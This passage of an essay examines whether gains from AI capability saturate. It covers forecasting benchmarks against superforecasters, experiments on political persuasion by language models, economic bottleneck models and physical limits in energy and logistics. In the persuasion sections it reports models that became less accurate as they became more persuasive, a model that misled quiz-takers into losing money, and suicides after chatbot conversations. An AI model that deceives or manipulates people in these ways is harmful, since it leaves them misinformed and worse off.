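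The ceiling of 40 applies to one decision about one project. A forecaster who advised on 1,000 such projects could add up to 40,000. An adviser could also add more than 40 by designing a better project, although that goes beyond forecasting.

### How AI compares with the best forecasters

ForecastBench is the best-known comparison between AI and superforecasters, who are people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. Its dataset questions concern published figures such as share prices, and its market questions come from forecasting platforms such as Polymarket, where people bet on events. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the best system, from the company Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters (p = 0.41), as were systems from xAI and Google DeepMind.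 Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and combines forecasts from several models.

The superforecasters made their predictions in July 2024, so the institute had to adjust for the difficulty of later questions. It acknowledges that this adjustment becomes less reliable over time and planned a new human round for autumn 2026. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* also objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although teams do better than individuals. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, but the objection is fair because Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction gives particular weight to teams.

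The forecasting platform Metaculus runs a test that meets both objections. Each season, ten professional forecasters answer new questions, which they can discuss. Metaculus combines their answers and compares them with the combined answers of the ten best bots, which can't see the professionals' forecasts. For a yes-or-no question, the bots' score is 100 × ln(b/p), where b and p are the probabilities that the bots and the professionals gave to the actual outcome. A score of zero is a tie. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the scores for six seasons, and the last column below converts them into probabilities.

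| Season | Bots' average score | Probability bots gave to the actual outcome, compared with professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | about 11% lower |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | about 9% lower |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | about 16% lower |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | about 18% lower |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | about 1% lower |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about 0.3% lower |

In summer 2026 the professionals led by 0.26 points per question. This is effectively a tie, because two equally good teams would differ by at least that much about 94 per cent of the time (p = 0.935). Individually, the professionals still did slightly better than the bots, and four of them beat every bot.

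In 2025 the forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. He now thinks they are close (*Tetlock Among the Machines*, 2026), and notes that a bot was leading Metaculus's open summer tournament on 20 August. He works with Preseen, a company that builds AI forecasters.

### Copying market prices

AI systems might do well on market questions by copying the market. ForecastBench gives forecasters each question's market price from ten days before their forecasts are due. Good Judgment points out that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it had seen. A model that only copied prices would improve until it matched the market and then stop improving, which would look like a ceiling on forecasting.

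Dominus (2026) tested this objection in *The Copier Line* by calculating the score of a forecaster that only copies the displayed price. On ForecastBench's scale, where always saying 50 per cent earns 50 points, this forecaster scores 70.93. ForecastBench's own baseline models score 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, so most of their margin over 50 points comes from the price, and they would score higher by copying it exactly. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the price, and none demonstrably beat it after Dominus corrected for the number of tests.

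Cassi's system, with about 76.6 points, and the superforecasters, with about 75.6, came closest to beating it. They had seen the price too. Cassi may have looked up a newer price, but copying the market on the day forecasts were due would have earned only 72.26 points, so copying alone doesn't explain Cassi's score, although luck might.

The *Financial Times* compared an AI system with the market on the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions. According to Good Judgment, the AI did as well as the market but relied heavily on market prices. Before the rate cut of September 2025, the superforecasters were certain it would come, while the market put the chance in the low 90s and the AI briefly fell below 90 per cent. When an event happens, a 90 per cent forecast has a Brier score only 0.01 worse than a forecast of certainty, so it would take many such meetings to show that the superforecasters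 were better.

### How much room is left

A 2010 study by Sharad Goel, Daniel Reeves and colleagues suggests that the ceiling is low. It compared prediction markets with simple statistical models and found that the markets' errors were only about 3 per cent smaller for American football and 6 per cent smaller for box-office takings. If bettors with money at stake can barely improve on a formula that uses home advantage and each team's record, most of the remaining error may be chance.

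Scott Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* that sport is a poor guide, because leagues use salary caps and drafts to keep teams evenly matched. He also argued that the markets' gain looks small only in absolute terms, since it was half as large as the gain from knowing how good the two teams were.

Goel and Reeves had anticipated the point about even matches. When they looked only at games between a team with a winning record and one with a losing record, the best market's typical error was 13.0 points, compared with 13.5 for the model that used the teams' records. The market's advantage was small even in these games, so salary caps aren't the full explanation.

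Alexander's comparison with world events is stronger. Someone who always said 50 per cent would score 0.25 on the Brier scale. The sports markets beat that by about 0.04, and Metaculus's professionals, who mostly answer geopolitical questions, beat it by about 0.13. World events are evidently easier to predict than football matches. But the professionals still have an error of about 0.12, and the comparison doesn't show how much of that error a better forecaster could remove.

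Alexander estimated how good AI might become at forecasting, using a Metaculus-based scale on which the average person scores about 0, the best AI forecasters about 30, professionals about 35 and a perfect forecaster about 100. He made three guesses, which he calls anchors, and for each he worked out how far the AI would move a prediction market from 50 per cent if the event was going to happen.

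| Assumption | AI's highest score | Market moves from 50% to |
|---|---|---|
| AI improves on the best people as much as markets improved on simple models | 56 | 54% |
| AI improves on them as much as the elite team Samotsvety did on professional superforecasters | 65 | 56% |
| The best forecasters are as far from perfect as the best chess players | 85 | 62% |

Alexander acknowledges that these calculations are rough. The chess anchor is the weakest because chess involves no chance, so it can't be used to estimate how much of politics depends on chance. He gives about a 70 per cent probability that AI will far surpass the best people.

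Improvements of this size would matter for only some decisions. The firm in the earlier example should go ahead whenever the chance of success is above about 44 per cent. A forecast that moved its estimate from 50 per cent to 54 or 46 would be worth nothing, because the firm would go ahead either way. Moving the estimate to 62 or 38 would be worth 5.8. Alexander expects further gains from AI that is better at designing policies and at noticing risks nobody has asked about.

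### Why parity is not yet a plateau

The results from 2026 fit both an AI that is levelling off just above human performance and one that will go far past it, since either would be roughly level with the best people at some point. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* cited a projection by the Forecasting Research Institute that parity would come by mid-2027, and the institute reported parity in July 2026. So progress didn't slow down on the way to the human level, but that is little evidence of what happens above it.

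The most recent change on Metaculus is too small to settle the question. The bots gained about one point between spring and summer 2026, which could easily be chance (p = 0.784). The size of the professionals' lead in spring is also uncertain. *FutureEval Spring Results* gives a range from minus 2.4 to almost 5 points, based on 99 questions. Halving that range would take about four times as many questions.

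The spring tournament shows that some models could still improve by reasoning more. Metaculus ran two versions of eight models, and in all eight pairs the version that reasoned more before answering won. With more reasoning, GPT-5.1's average score against other bots rose from 4.56 to 11.32. Adding more bots to a team was less useful. In summer, a team of the ten best bots almost tied with the professionals, but a team of all 274 lost to them by about 12 points.

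Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI won't outperform trained people at forecasting has survived so far, because bots have only matched them. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* estimates that bots are improving by 0.9 points a month on Alexander's scale. If that continued for a year, they would gain about 11 points and be well ahead of the professionals. Alexander expects a good indication within a year and a decisive answer within two.

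AI forecasts can become more useful even if their accuracy stops improving. Alexander asked one system how likely it was that the rate of colds would halve by 2040, and got an answer in five minutes for $8. Few people would ask a team of superforecasters, because it could take weeks and charge tens of thousands of dollars.

### Larger models and political persuasion

The idea of irreducible error is harder to apply to persuasion. When listeners are unmoved, no equivalent of p(1 − p) shows how many of them a better argument would have convinced. Researchers have instead tested whether stronger models change more minds.

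Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of a Log Scaling Law for Political Persuasion*, had 24 language models write short messages about ten US political issues. Of the 25,982 Americans in the experiment, some read a message by a model, some read one by a human researcher, and a control group read nothing. A message from a model of average size moved opinion by 5.77 percentage points towards the position it argued for.

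Larger models were more persuasive, but the returns diminished sharply. Each tenfold increase in parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) raised persuasiveness by about 2.9 percentage points. Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo, the most advanced models in the test, were not significantly more persuasive than a model with 7 billion parameters. No model was significantly more persuasive than the human writers.

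A logarithmic curve has no ceiling, so this pattern alone doesn't show that persuasion saturates. The argument for a ceiling comes from how the researchers explain the curve. They scored each message on whether it was coherent, stayed on topic and argued for the intended side. Small models often failed at this. Once the researchers controlled for these scores, model size no longer had a significant effect on persuasiveness. The best models already had full marks, so making them larger couldn't raise their scores. The researchers hadn't planned this analysis beforehand, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

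### Why a limit on size is not a limit on persuasion

The 2024 experiment tested only short written messages from models not trained to persuade. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) changed both conditions in three experiments with 76,977 people in the UK. Participants discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models, for about nine minutes on average. Conversation was more persuasive than a 200-word message by 41 per cent for GPT-4o and 52 per cent for GPT-4.5.

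Each tenfold increase in training compute still added about 1.6 percentage points. But post-training, the further training a model gets after it has learned to predict text, could matter more. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their post-training were 3.5 points apart, more than the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in compute.

The researchers also built a second model to predict how persuasive each reply would be. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This method raised the effect of a small 8-billion-parameter model from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with the older version of GPT-4o. It helped the leading commercial models much less.

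Telling the model to give people facts and evidence worked best, moving opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 points for simply telling it to be as persuasive as it could. Each extra factual claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points. Other approaches, such as appealing to the listener's moral values, did worse than the simple instruction to be persuasive.

Many of the claims were wrong, and the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. A more persuasive model could therefore help a campaign while leaving voters worse informed, in which case the private return to persuasion would exceed the social return.

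Persuasion may still have a ceiling, but it would have to come from the audience. People will listen to only so many facts in nine minutes, and some won't change their minds whatever they hear. The effects also fade, with participants retaining only about 40 per cent of the change in their views a month after talking to GPT-4o.

Comparisons with human persuaders give mixed results. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found insufficient evidence of any overall difference. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) describes an experiment by Salvi and colleagues with 900 participants, in which GPT-4 had 81 per cent higher odds of persuading someone than a human. But only GPT-4 had personal information about its listeners, so the comparison doesn't isolate the model's skill. In Hackenburg's larger experiments, personal information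 added less than one point.

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that newer models were more persuasive than real campaign advertisements, whereas older models had been indistinguishable from them. Of the four models, Claude Sonnet 4 had the largest effect and Grok 4 the smallest. This suggests that models are still becoming more persuasive. It doesn't show that AI is more persuasive than a trained person in conversation, because the comparison was with advertisements, which can't answer a voter's objections.

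### Persuasion at the listener's expense

None of these political experiments tests Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, because participants lose nothing by changing an opinion in a survey. Narayanan and Kapoor make the same criticism of an earlier evaluation of dangerous AI abilities. The largest sacrifice it asked for was donating a £20 bonus to charity, which many people would do without any persuasion.

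Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues came closer in *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (2025). People took a quiz for money while a language model or a paid human tried to steer them towards right or wrong answers. The model was more successful than the humans in both directions, and those it misled earned less. But these people had been deceived about which answer was right. It is unclear from Narayanan and Kapoor's wording whether this counts, or whether the listener must know that the act is harmful.

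*AI Is Not Normal Technology* argues that the prediction is already close to false, citing suicides that followed long conversations with chatbots. These cases show a serious risk to vulnerable people, but they can't show whether AI is more persuasive than a trained person, because there is no comparison with what a person would have achieved in the same conversations.

Researchers could test this directly by giving participants money and letting them keep it unless they agreed to a request that brought them no benefit. AI systems and trained negotiators would have the same amount of time to persuade them, and the researchers would raise the sum until neither succeeded. If people gave up £50 to a negotiator but £200 to an AI, the prediction would be wrong for losses of that size. Research ethics would rule out much larger losses, so the experiment couldn't show whether AI could talk someone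 into a dangerous act.

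## How scarce complements cap the value of intelligence

Even if AI kept getting better at one task, the whole process might gain little, because someone still has to do the rest of the work. Suppose a surveyor takes eight hours to report on a house, two inspecting it and six in the office checking records, estimating repairs and writing. An AI system that does the office work ten times as fast cuts the six hours to 36 minutes, so the surveyor can cover about three houses in the eight hours that one used to take. A system a hundred times as fast raises that to 3.9 houses. No system that speeds up only the office work can raise it above four, because each inspection still takes two hours.

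Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 that extra processors could speed up a program only so far:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/k)

Here p is the fraction of the original time spent on the part that gets faster, and k is how many times faster that part becomes. For the surveyor, p is 0.75. As k grows, p/k shrinks towards zero, so the speed-up approaches 1/(1 − p), which is 4. The quality of the reports has a similar limit, since even the best writer can't describe a damp wall that nobody noticed.

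### From one process to a whole economy

Amdahl's law assumes that every report needs a full inspection. Across an economy, people can usually replace one thing with another to some extent. A buyer might accept a valuation based on records alone, for instance. Economists often describe this with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution, known as a CES function:

Y = [s·X^ρ + (1 − s)·N^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

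Y is total output, X is the amount of work done on tasks that AI performs, and N is the amount done on all other tasks. Each is measured relative to today, so all three start at 1. AI tasks account for a share s of today's spending. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how readily buyers switch between the two kinds of task. If AI tasks become 1 per cent cheaper relative to other tasks, buyers use about σ per cent more of them relative to the others. The symbol ρ is shorthand used in the formula.

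If σ is 1/2, then ρ is −1 and the function becomes

Y = 1 / (s/X + (1 − s)/N)

With N fixed at 1, this is Amdahl's law again, with s in place of p and X in place of k. As the productivity of the AI tasks grows without limit, s/X approaches zero and output approaches 1/(1 − s). If AI tasks account for a third of spending (s = 1/3), output can't exceed 1.5 times today's level. A tenfold increase in X already raises output to 1.43 times today's level, so most of the gain comes early.

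The ceiling is higher if the money saved on AI tasks can pay for more of the other tasks. Spending on the other tasks then rises from 1 − s of the total to all of it, so N rises to 1/(1 − s) and the formula gives output of 1/(1 − s)². With s at one third, N rises to 1.5 and output to 2.25. This shift in spending takes longer, because people have to retrain and firms have to buy different equipment. Some inputs, such as land in a city centre, can hardly increase.

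For any σ below 1, the ceiling is (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)) if other inputs are fixed and (1/(1 − s))^(1/(1 − σ)) if resources can move. When σ is above 1, ρ is positive, so X^ρ and output both grow without limit. The table shows both cases for s = 1/3.

| σ | Output if AI does 1,000 times as much and other inputs are fixed | Ceiling with other inputs fixed | Ceiling if resources can move |
|---|---|---|---|
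| 0.3 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| 0.6 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| 0.9 | 5.9 | 38 | 58 |
| 1 | 10 | none | none |
| 2 | 126 | none | none |

The effect of AI on output changes gradually as the elasticity of substitution, σ, passes 1. When σ is 0.9, output has a ceiling, but even a thousandfold increase in AI work would leave output far below it. Economists who agree that σ is below 1 can therefore still disagree widely about how much AI could add.

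### Infinite software

The Stanford economist Chad Jones illustrates the ceiling with software, which makes up about 2 per cent of US GDP. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), he calculates that an infinite amount of software would make Americans only about 2 per cent richer. The formula gives the same result if σ is 1/2 and other inputs are fixed, since 1/0.98 is about 1.02. If resources can move, the gain is 4.1 per cent.

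Chad Jones calls the tasks that hold back the rest "weak links", and gives the example of the rubber seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. He notes that each of us has about 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s but is not 100 million times as productive. He also points out that a person still has to decide which matrix to invert, even though a computer can invert it almost instantly.

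The 2 per cent figure covers only what people now spend on software. If a program could drive a lorry, some of the money now spent on drivers would go to software instead, which would raise s. The example therefore shows roughly what unlimited software would be worth for today's uses, but it is a poor guide to the value of software that can do new things.

In a larger example, the gain depends heavily on σ and on whether resources can move. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports another of Chad Jones's illustrations, in which AI replaces all cognitive labour, which makes up half of the economy's inputs, and GDP rises by 19 per cent. The formula gives the same figure if σ is 0.2 and other inputs are fixed. With the same σ, GDP would rise by about 138 per cent if resources could move. With σ at 1/2, GDP would double if other inputs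 were fixed and quadruple if resources could move.

### A physical sector and an intelligence sector

Kording and Marinescu use a CES function to explain why returns to intelligence might saturate across the whole economy. In their model, an intelligence sector does everything that people can do remotely, such as accounting. A physical sector does everything that requires a body, a machine or someone's presence. Surgery, courtroom advocacy and classroom teaching count as physical, even though they require a lot of thought. Total output depends on both sectors, with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.6 between them.

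Each sector combines capital and labour. In the intelligence sector, AI and people replace each other fairly easily (elasticity of substitution σ = 2.2). This sector has slightly diminishing returns, so doubling its inputs raises its output by about 92 per cent. In the physical sector, machines and people are complements (σ = 0.6). Workers move between the two sectors until wages are equal.

If the physical sector's output stays fixed while AI grows, total output approaches a ceiling. Kording's *Intelligence saturation* compares this to baseball. However well a player's brain predicts the ball's path, some balls are too fast or too far away for the body to reach.

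The ceiling may still be high. With the paper's baseline values, unlimited AI could raise output to about 3.2 times what it was when AI took over the last intelligence task. But that figure depends on the weight of the physical sector, which Kording and Marinescu chose for illustration. Raising the weight from 0.20 to 0.35 lowers the figure to 1.9.

Automation has two opposing effects on wages in the model. Better plans and diagnoses make builders and nurses more productive, which raises their pay. But people who lose office jobs compete for physical work, which lowers it. In the baseline simulation, wages rise and then fall as the share of intelligence tasks performed by AI grows from zero to 100 per cent, with the amount of AI held fixed. Kording and Marinescu chose two of the model's weights to illustrate this pattern, so it is not a forecast. With the physical sector's weight at 0.35,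 wages rise across the whole range.

Automation takes five years in these simulations, and wages follow a different path if the amount of AI grows during that time. If AI doubles every six months, which is about a thousandfold increase over the five years, wages rise quickly and then level off. If it doubles every two years, wages rise more slowly but don't fall. If substitution between the sectors is also made easier by raising σ to 1.33, wages fall before automation is complete and then grow slowly without limit, which hurts workers during the transition but helps them later.

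The model treats AI as a quantity of effective computing, which can come from more chips or better algorithms. The ceiling therefore applies to extra copies and speed as well as to capability, and it doesn't show how capable a system has to be before a particular task stops benefiting.

A more serious objection, from a reader of Kording's post, is that better AI would also expand the physical sector if robots are limited mainly by their intelligence rather than their hardware. The sector's output would then no longer be fixed, and the ceiling would rise as AI improved.

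### Estimates of σ

Nobody has directly measured σ between the physical and intelligence sectors. Kording and Marinescu used the figure for capital and labour in US manufacturing, reasoning that capital resembles a physical input and labour an intelligence input. The match is loose, since warehouse workers do physical work but count as labour, and a firm's software does intelligence work but counts as capital. Other economists have used figures from different sources.

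| Inputs compared | Estimated σ |
|---|---|
| Capital and labour, average across many studies | 0.3 |
| Capital and labour, US industries | 0.4 to 0.5 |
| Capital and labour, US manufacturing | 0.5 to 0.7 |
| Skilled and unskilled workers | mostly 1 to 3, perhaps 4 |
| Remote and in-person work, US data including the pandemic | 12.9 |

*Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) sets the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, at 0.3. Jones and Tonetti argue that estimates of the elasticity between capital and labour are too high to use for tasks. When machines become cheaper, firms buy more of them for the tasks machines already do, and also give machines some tasks that people used to do. This makes capital and labour look easier to substitute for each other, even if every task remains as necessary as before.

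They also cite the share of US business income that goes to computers. If σ were above 1, firms would have responded to falling prices by buying so much more computing that its share rose. The share rose in the late 1990s, from about 3.7 to 4.3 per cent, but has since fallen to 3.0 per cent. The long decline fits a σ below 1, though the earlier rise suggests new uses can outweigh falling prices for several years.

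Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) use 0.5 in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a value that goes back to an estimate across three broad groups of occupations. They note that other estimates range from below 1 to above 1. Chad Jones co-authored both papers, so he used two different values in the same year. When AI tasks are a third of spending and resources can move, raising the value from 0.3 to 0.5 raises the ceiling from 1.8 to 2.25.

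### Barnett's evidence from remote work

Matthew Barnett argued for a much higher value in Epoch AI's *Consequences of automating remote work*. He asked how much US output would grow if AI could do every task that a person can do from home on a computer. He used GPT-4o to classify the tasks in a US government database, and it labelled 34 per cent of them as remote. Most jobs mix remote and non-remote tasks. The five most important tasks were all remote in only about 13 per cent of occupations.

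To estimate σ, Barnett looked at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. Roughly a third of US workers switched to remote work, yet GDP fell by only about 9 per cent between the end of 2019 and the second quarter of 2020, partly because some people stopped working. If in-person work were hard to replace, he argues, GDP should have fallen much more. He also fitted a CES function to US data since 2008 and got a σ of 12.9, though he warns that the exact number is unreliable.

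Barnett therefore considered values of σ from 0.5 to 10. He assumed that AI would increase remote work 100- to 1,000-fold, and that half of the remote workers it displaced would move to in-person tasks. GDP roughly doubles when σ is 0.5. When σ is 10, Barnett estimates that GDP increases more than tenfold. With that value, the formula gives an increase of about 30-fold if remote work grows 100-fold, and about 300-fold if it grows 1,000-fold. Barnett thinks the high value of σ is more likely.

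Barnett calls 0.5 a pessimistic lower bound for σ. He took it from studies of food and other goods, which are poor substitutes for each other. But Jones and Tonetti's value is lower. With σ at 0.3 and Barnett's other assumptions, GDP would rise by about 50 per cent instead of doubling.

The pandemic is weak evidence for a high σ because most of the work that moved home stayed the same. Accountants still produced accounts, and hospitals still needed nurses at the bedside. A published critique of Barnett's estimate adds that the tasks people moved online were the ones best suited to it, so we can infer little about the rest from their success. Government support also helped keep output up. Barnett acknowledges that GDP figures may have missed a fall in quality, for example when doctors saw patients by video.

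Barnett also accepts that output may have held up because many more tasks can be done remotely than his figure of 34 per cent, rather than because σ is high. He replies that AI would still have a very large effect, since it could do all of those tasks. He is partly right. If 60 per cent of work were remote and σ were 0.5, output could rise 2.5 times with other inputs fixed, or 6.25 times if every displaced worker moved to in-person work. Those gains are large but capped, unlike the gains in his preferred scenario.

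### Why small changes are a poor guide to large ones

The elasticity of substitution between AI tasks and other tasks, σ, has little effect on output when AI improves slightly. If AI tasks account for a third of spending and AI does 10 per cent more of them, output rises by 3.0 per cent when σ is 0.3 and by 3.3 per cent when σ is 2. If AI does a thousand times as many, output rises to 1.2 times today's level when σ is 0.3 and to 126 times when σ is 2. Economists have to estimate σ from past changes much closer to 10 per cent than to a thousandfold, so a small error in the data can cause an enormous error in forecasts for much larger changes.

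When changes are modest, a simple rule that doesn't use σ works well for estimating the gain in productivity. It multiplies the fall in the cost of each task by the task's share of spending. For the middle scenario in 2030, the rule gives a gain of 3.2 per cent, while Korinek and colleagues get 2.9 per cent from the full model. They use the full model for their scenarios because the rule may not be accurate enough for more extreme change.

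Even a precise estimate of σ could mislead, because σ may change as AI spreads. The critique of Barnett illustrates this with a model of an accounting firm and a bricklaying firm. Customers switch easily from one firm's services to the other's, but neither firm can replace its in-person workers with remote ones. When remote work first becomes cheaper, customers buy more accounting and less bricklaying, and the economy appears to have a σ of about 10. Once nearly everyone has switched, little bricklaying is left to replace, and the accounting firm's need for in-person work limits output.

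How soon this happens depends on how much in-person work the accountants need. If in-person work has a weight of 1 per cent in their firm, a thousandfold increase in remote work raises total output about 50-fold. If the weight is 25 per cent, output stops growing at about 2.3 times its starting level, even though σ again starts at about 10. With a constant σ of 10, output would have risen 300-fold. The two-firm economy is invented, so it can't show where the real limit is, but it shows that no estimate of today's σ can rule out a limit.

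### Reorganising around a bottleneck

Past data can also make σ look too low, because firms redesign their work when a bottleneck becomes expensive enough. When the office work took six hours, the surveyor had little reason to shorten a two-hour inspection. Once the office work takes minutes, the inspection accounts for almost all the time a report takes. The firm might then ask owners to film the easy rooms and send the surveyor only to the roof and cellar. If that halves the inspection to one hour, the surveyor's maximum output rises from four times the original level to eight.

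The firm could also divide the job differently. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2025), in *The Economic Impacts of Generative AI on the Structure of Work*, model firms that choose how to group the steps of production into jobs. Narrower jobs let people specialise, which saves on wages, but they require more coordination. The survey firm might send less qualified inspectors to the houses and have one experienced surveyor judge what they find, but it would then have to handle the questions that pass between them.

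These choices affect σ for the whole economy. In their later paper on chains of AI tasks, Demirer and colleagues assume that each firm needs its inputs in fixed proportions, so no firm can replace human work with managing AI. But under certain assumptions about how well different firms use AI, the firms together have a CES production function, and the way they organise work determines its parameters. A σ estimated from today's firms therefore partly reflects jobs designed before AI could do much of the work.

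As long as some necessary task remains scarce, reorganising can raise the ceiling only until another task becomes the bottleneck. How far the ceiling can rise depends on how many tasks AI and other machines eventually take over, which is a separate dispute from the one about σ. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) finds much of Chad Jones's argument sensible but predicts far faster growth, mainly because it expects automation to happen earlier.

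Under this formula, with σ at 1/2 and other inputs fixed, automating tasks that make up half of today's spending can at most double output. Automating 90 per cent raises the limit to ten times today's output, and automating 99 per cent raises it to a hundred times. Automating the last few tasks can therefore increase output far more than automating all the earlier ones, even if those tasks seemed a minor part of the work at the start.

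## Physical limits in manufacturing, transport and energy

In factories, transport and energy, intelligence often depends on scarce physical inputs, such as fuel, machine time or the machines themselves. The gain a more intelligent controller can deliver depends on the headroom, which is the gap between current practice and the best that physics allows with the existing equipment.

Suppose a plant uses 1.3 units of energy to make something that its equipment could make with 1. The best possible controller would save 0.3 of the 1.3 units, or 23 per cent. A controller that eliminates half of this waste saves 11.5 per cent. A second improvement that eliminates half of the remaining waste saves only another 5.8 per cent.

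Estimates of how much energy a plant could save also depend on the minimum used for comparison. In a study of iron and steel, the U.S. Department of Energy (2015) compares the energy that typical plants use with what they would use with the best technology available worldwide, what they would use with technology that current research might produce, and the thermodynamic minimum, which is the least energy the process needs under ideal conditions. Commercial plants typically can't reach the thermodynamic minimum, so a plant can use much more energy than that even when a better controller would save little.

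### Cooling data centres

Data-centre operators measure efficiency by power usage effectiveness (PUE), the total energy a site uses divided by the energy its computing equipment uses. A site with no cooling or other overhead would have a PUE of 1. Google's average was already about 1.14 in 2011, according to Google (2012).

*DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) describes a machine-learning system that recommended settings for a live Google data centre. It cut cooling energy by 40 per cent, but total overhead by only 15 per cent, because overhead also includes electrical losses. At a site with a PUE (total energy divided by the energy used by computing equipment) of 1.14, that 15 per cent cut saves only 1.8 per cent of all the energy used. DeepMind reported in 2018 that a later version, which controlled the cooling directly, was saving around 30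 per cent of cooling energy on average.

The table shows how much energy a site could save by eliminating all its overhead. The 2025 figures come from Google's *Driving sustainable innovation for society*.

| | Average PUE | Largest possible saving of total energy |
|---|---|---|
| Google, 2011 | 1.14 | 12% |
| Google, 2025 | 1.09 | 8% |
| Industry, 2025 | 1.54 | 35% |

Between 2011 and 2025 Google cut its data-centre energy overhead by more than a third, but this reduced total energy per unit of computing equipment by only about 4 per cent. A typical operator could save much more, 35 per cent, but some of that would require new cooling equipment, so a better controller alone would save less.

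### Chiller plants and delivery routes

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) reports a test of a similar system on the chiller plants of a university campus and of a building with shops, flats and a clinic. Every five minutes the software compared up to 100,000 combinations of settings, discarded those likely to break the building's limits, and usually chose the one with the lowest predicted energy use. For three months it alternated daily with the existing rule-based controller. After adjusting for weather and demand, the researchers found energy savings of 9 per cent on the campus and 13 per cent in the other building.

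Engineers had tuned the old controller before the test, so an ordinary building might save more. But the savings shrank in hot weather and when demand was high. The researchers suggest that the software has few choices when equipment is running near its maximum capacity. The test also lasted only three months, too short to measure savings over a whole year, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cautions that two field experiments are not a broad rollout.

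Luo and his co-authors didn't calculate the lowest possible energy use, so nobody can say how near the two plants came to it. In *Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Control of a District Cooling Energy Plant* (2022), a learned controller cut energy costs by 8 per cent. Other researchers had reported comparable savings from model predictive control, which works out the best settings from a mathematical model of the plant. The two methods may have achieved similar savings because both are near the most that can be saved, but this is weak evidence because the results come from different plants.

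Delivery routes also have a minimum length, since a van has to visit every address. *UPS Optimizes Delivery Routes* (Holland, Levis and colleagues, 2017) describes ORION, the software that orders the stops for UPS's 55,000 US drivers. UPS expected it to save 100 million miles a year, or about seven miles per driver per working day. ORION cost $295 million to build and deploy, and UPS estimated the annual saving at $300 million to $400 million.

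No one knows how much further the routes could shrink. Vans leave as soon as workers have loaded them, which left too little time to calculate the exact optimum, so ORION uses faster approximate methods. Holland and his colleagues, who work for UPS, admit that ORION "is not as good as it can be" and that some drivers can beat it.

Better route-finding would not have brought ORION's savings much sooner, because staff had to correct maps, check data and train people. This took about six working days per route, or some 330,000 working days for 55,000 routes. Twenty-one drivers used ORION in 2008, and it did not reach all 55,000 routes until 2016.

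### Efficiency, speed and the stock of equipment

Thermodynamics sets the first physical limit. An engine that turns heat into work, such as a steam turbine, can convert at most 1 − C/H of the heat, where H and C are the temperatures, measured from absolute zero, at which it takes in and gives off heat. This limit holds no matter who or what controls the engine. For an engine that takes in heat at 600°C and gives it off at 30°C, the limit is 65 per cent.

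Materials and machines also limit how fast work can be done. A lorry that can't exceed 90 kilometres an hour needs at least five hours to travel 450 kilometres. A dispatcher can help the driver avoid queues but can't get the journey below five hours. Builders have to wait for concrete to harden. Slow processes also limit learning. Luo and his colleagues had no accurate simulator, and each plant produced only about 300 new data points a day, however fast their computers were.

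Finally, a firm can only use equipment that exists. *The key detail everyone's getting wrong about AI and the economy* (Körding and Marinescu) reports that manufacturing projects worth over $100 million take an average of 25.6 months to complete. The stock of robots also grows slowly. According to the International Federation of Robotics' *Press Releases*, factories worldwide had 5 million industrial robots in 2025, 9 per cent more than a year earlier. At that rate the number doubles every eight years. Factories installed over 600,000 robots that year, but the total rose by only about 400,000, so roughly a third of the new robots replaced old ones.

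### Redesigning the process

A more intelligent system could design a better process as well as tune existing equipment, and Google's figures show how much more redesign can achieve. Evans and Gao wrote in 2016 that Google got about 3.5 times as much computing from the same energy as five years earlier. Eliminating all the overhead in 2011 would have multiplied computing per unit of energy by only 1.14. Most of the improvement must therefore have come from changes to the computing itself, such as more efficient servers. People made most of those changes, so the figures are evidence that redesign is valuable, but not of how much of it AI could do.

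New materials can raise a ceiling in the same way. An affordable material that let the turbine run at 900°C would raise its theoretical limit from 65 to 74 per cent. Noah Smith suggests in his Noahpinion post that some materials, as well as plasmas and turbulent air, may follow "cloud laws", his term for patterns too complex for people to grasp but not for AI. He doesn't name a material that AI has found this way.

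Someone still has to build a redesign, which takes time. A reader of Körding and Marinescu's article objected that intelligence could also design robots and robot factories that multiply quickly. If robots could build enough factories and new robots to double their number every two years, there would be 32 times as many after ten years, compared with 2.4 times as many at the current growth rate of 9 per cent a year. The stock of equipment would then limit output for years rather than generations, although the first few doublings would still depend on today's factories and suppliers.

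### Capturing what factory workers know

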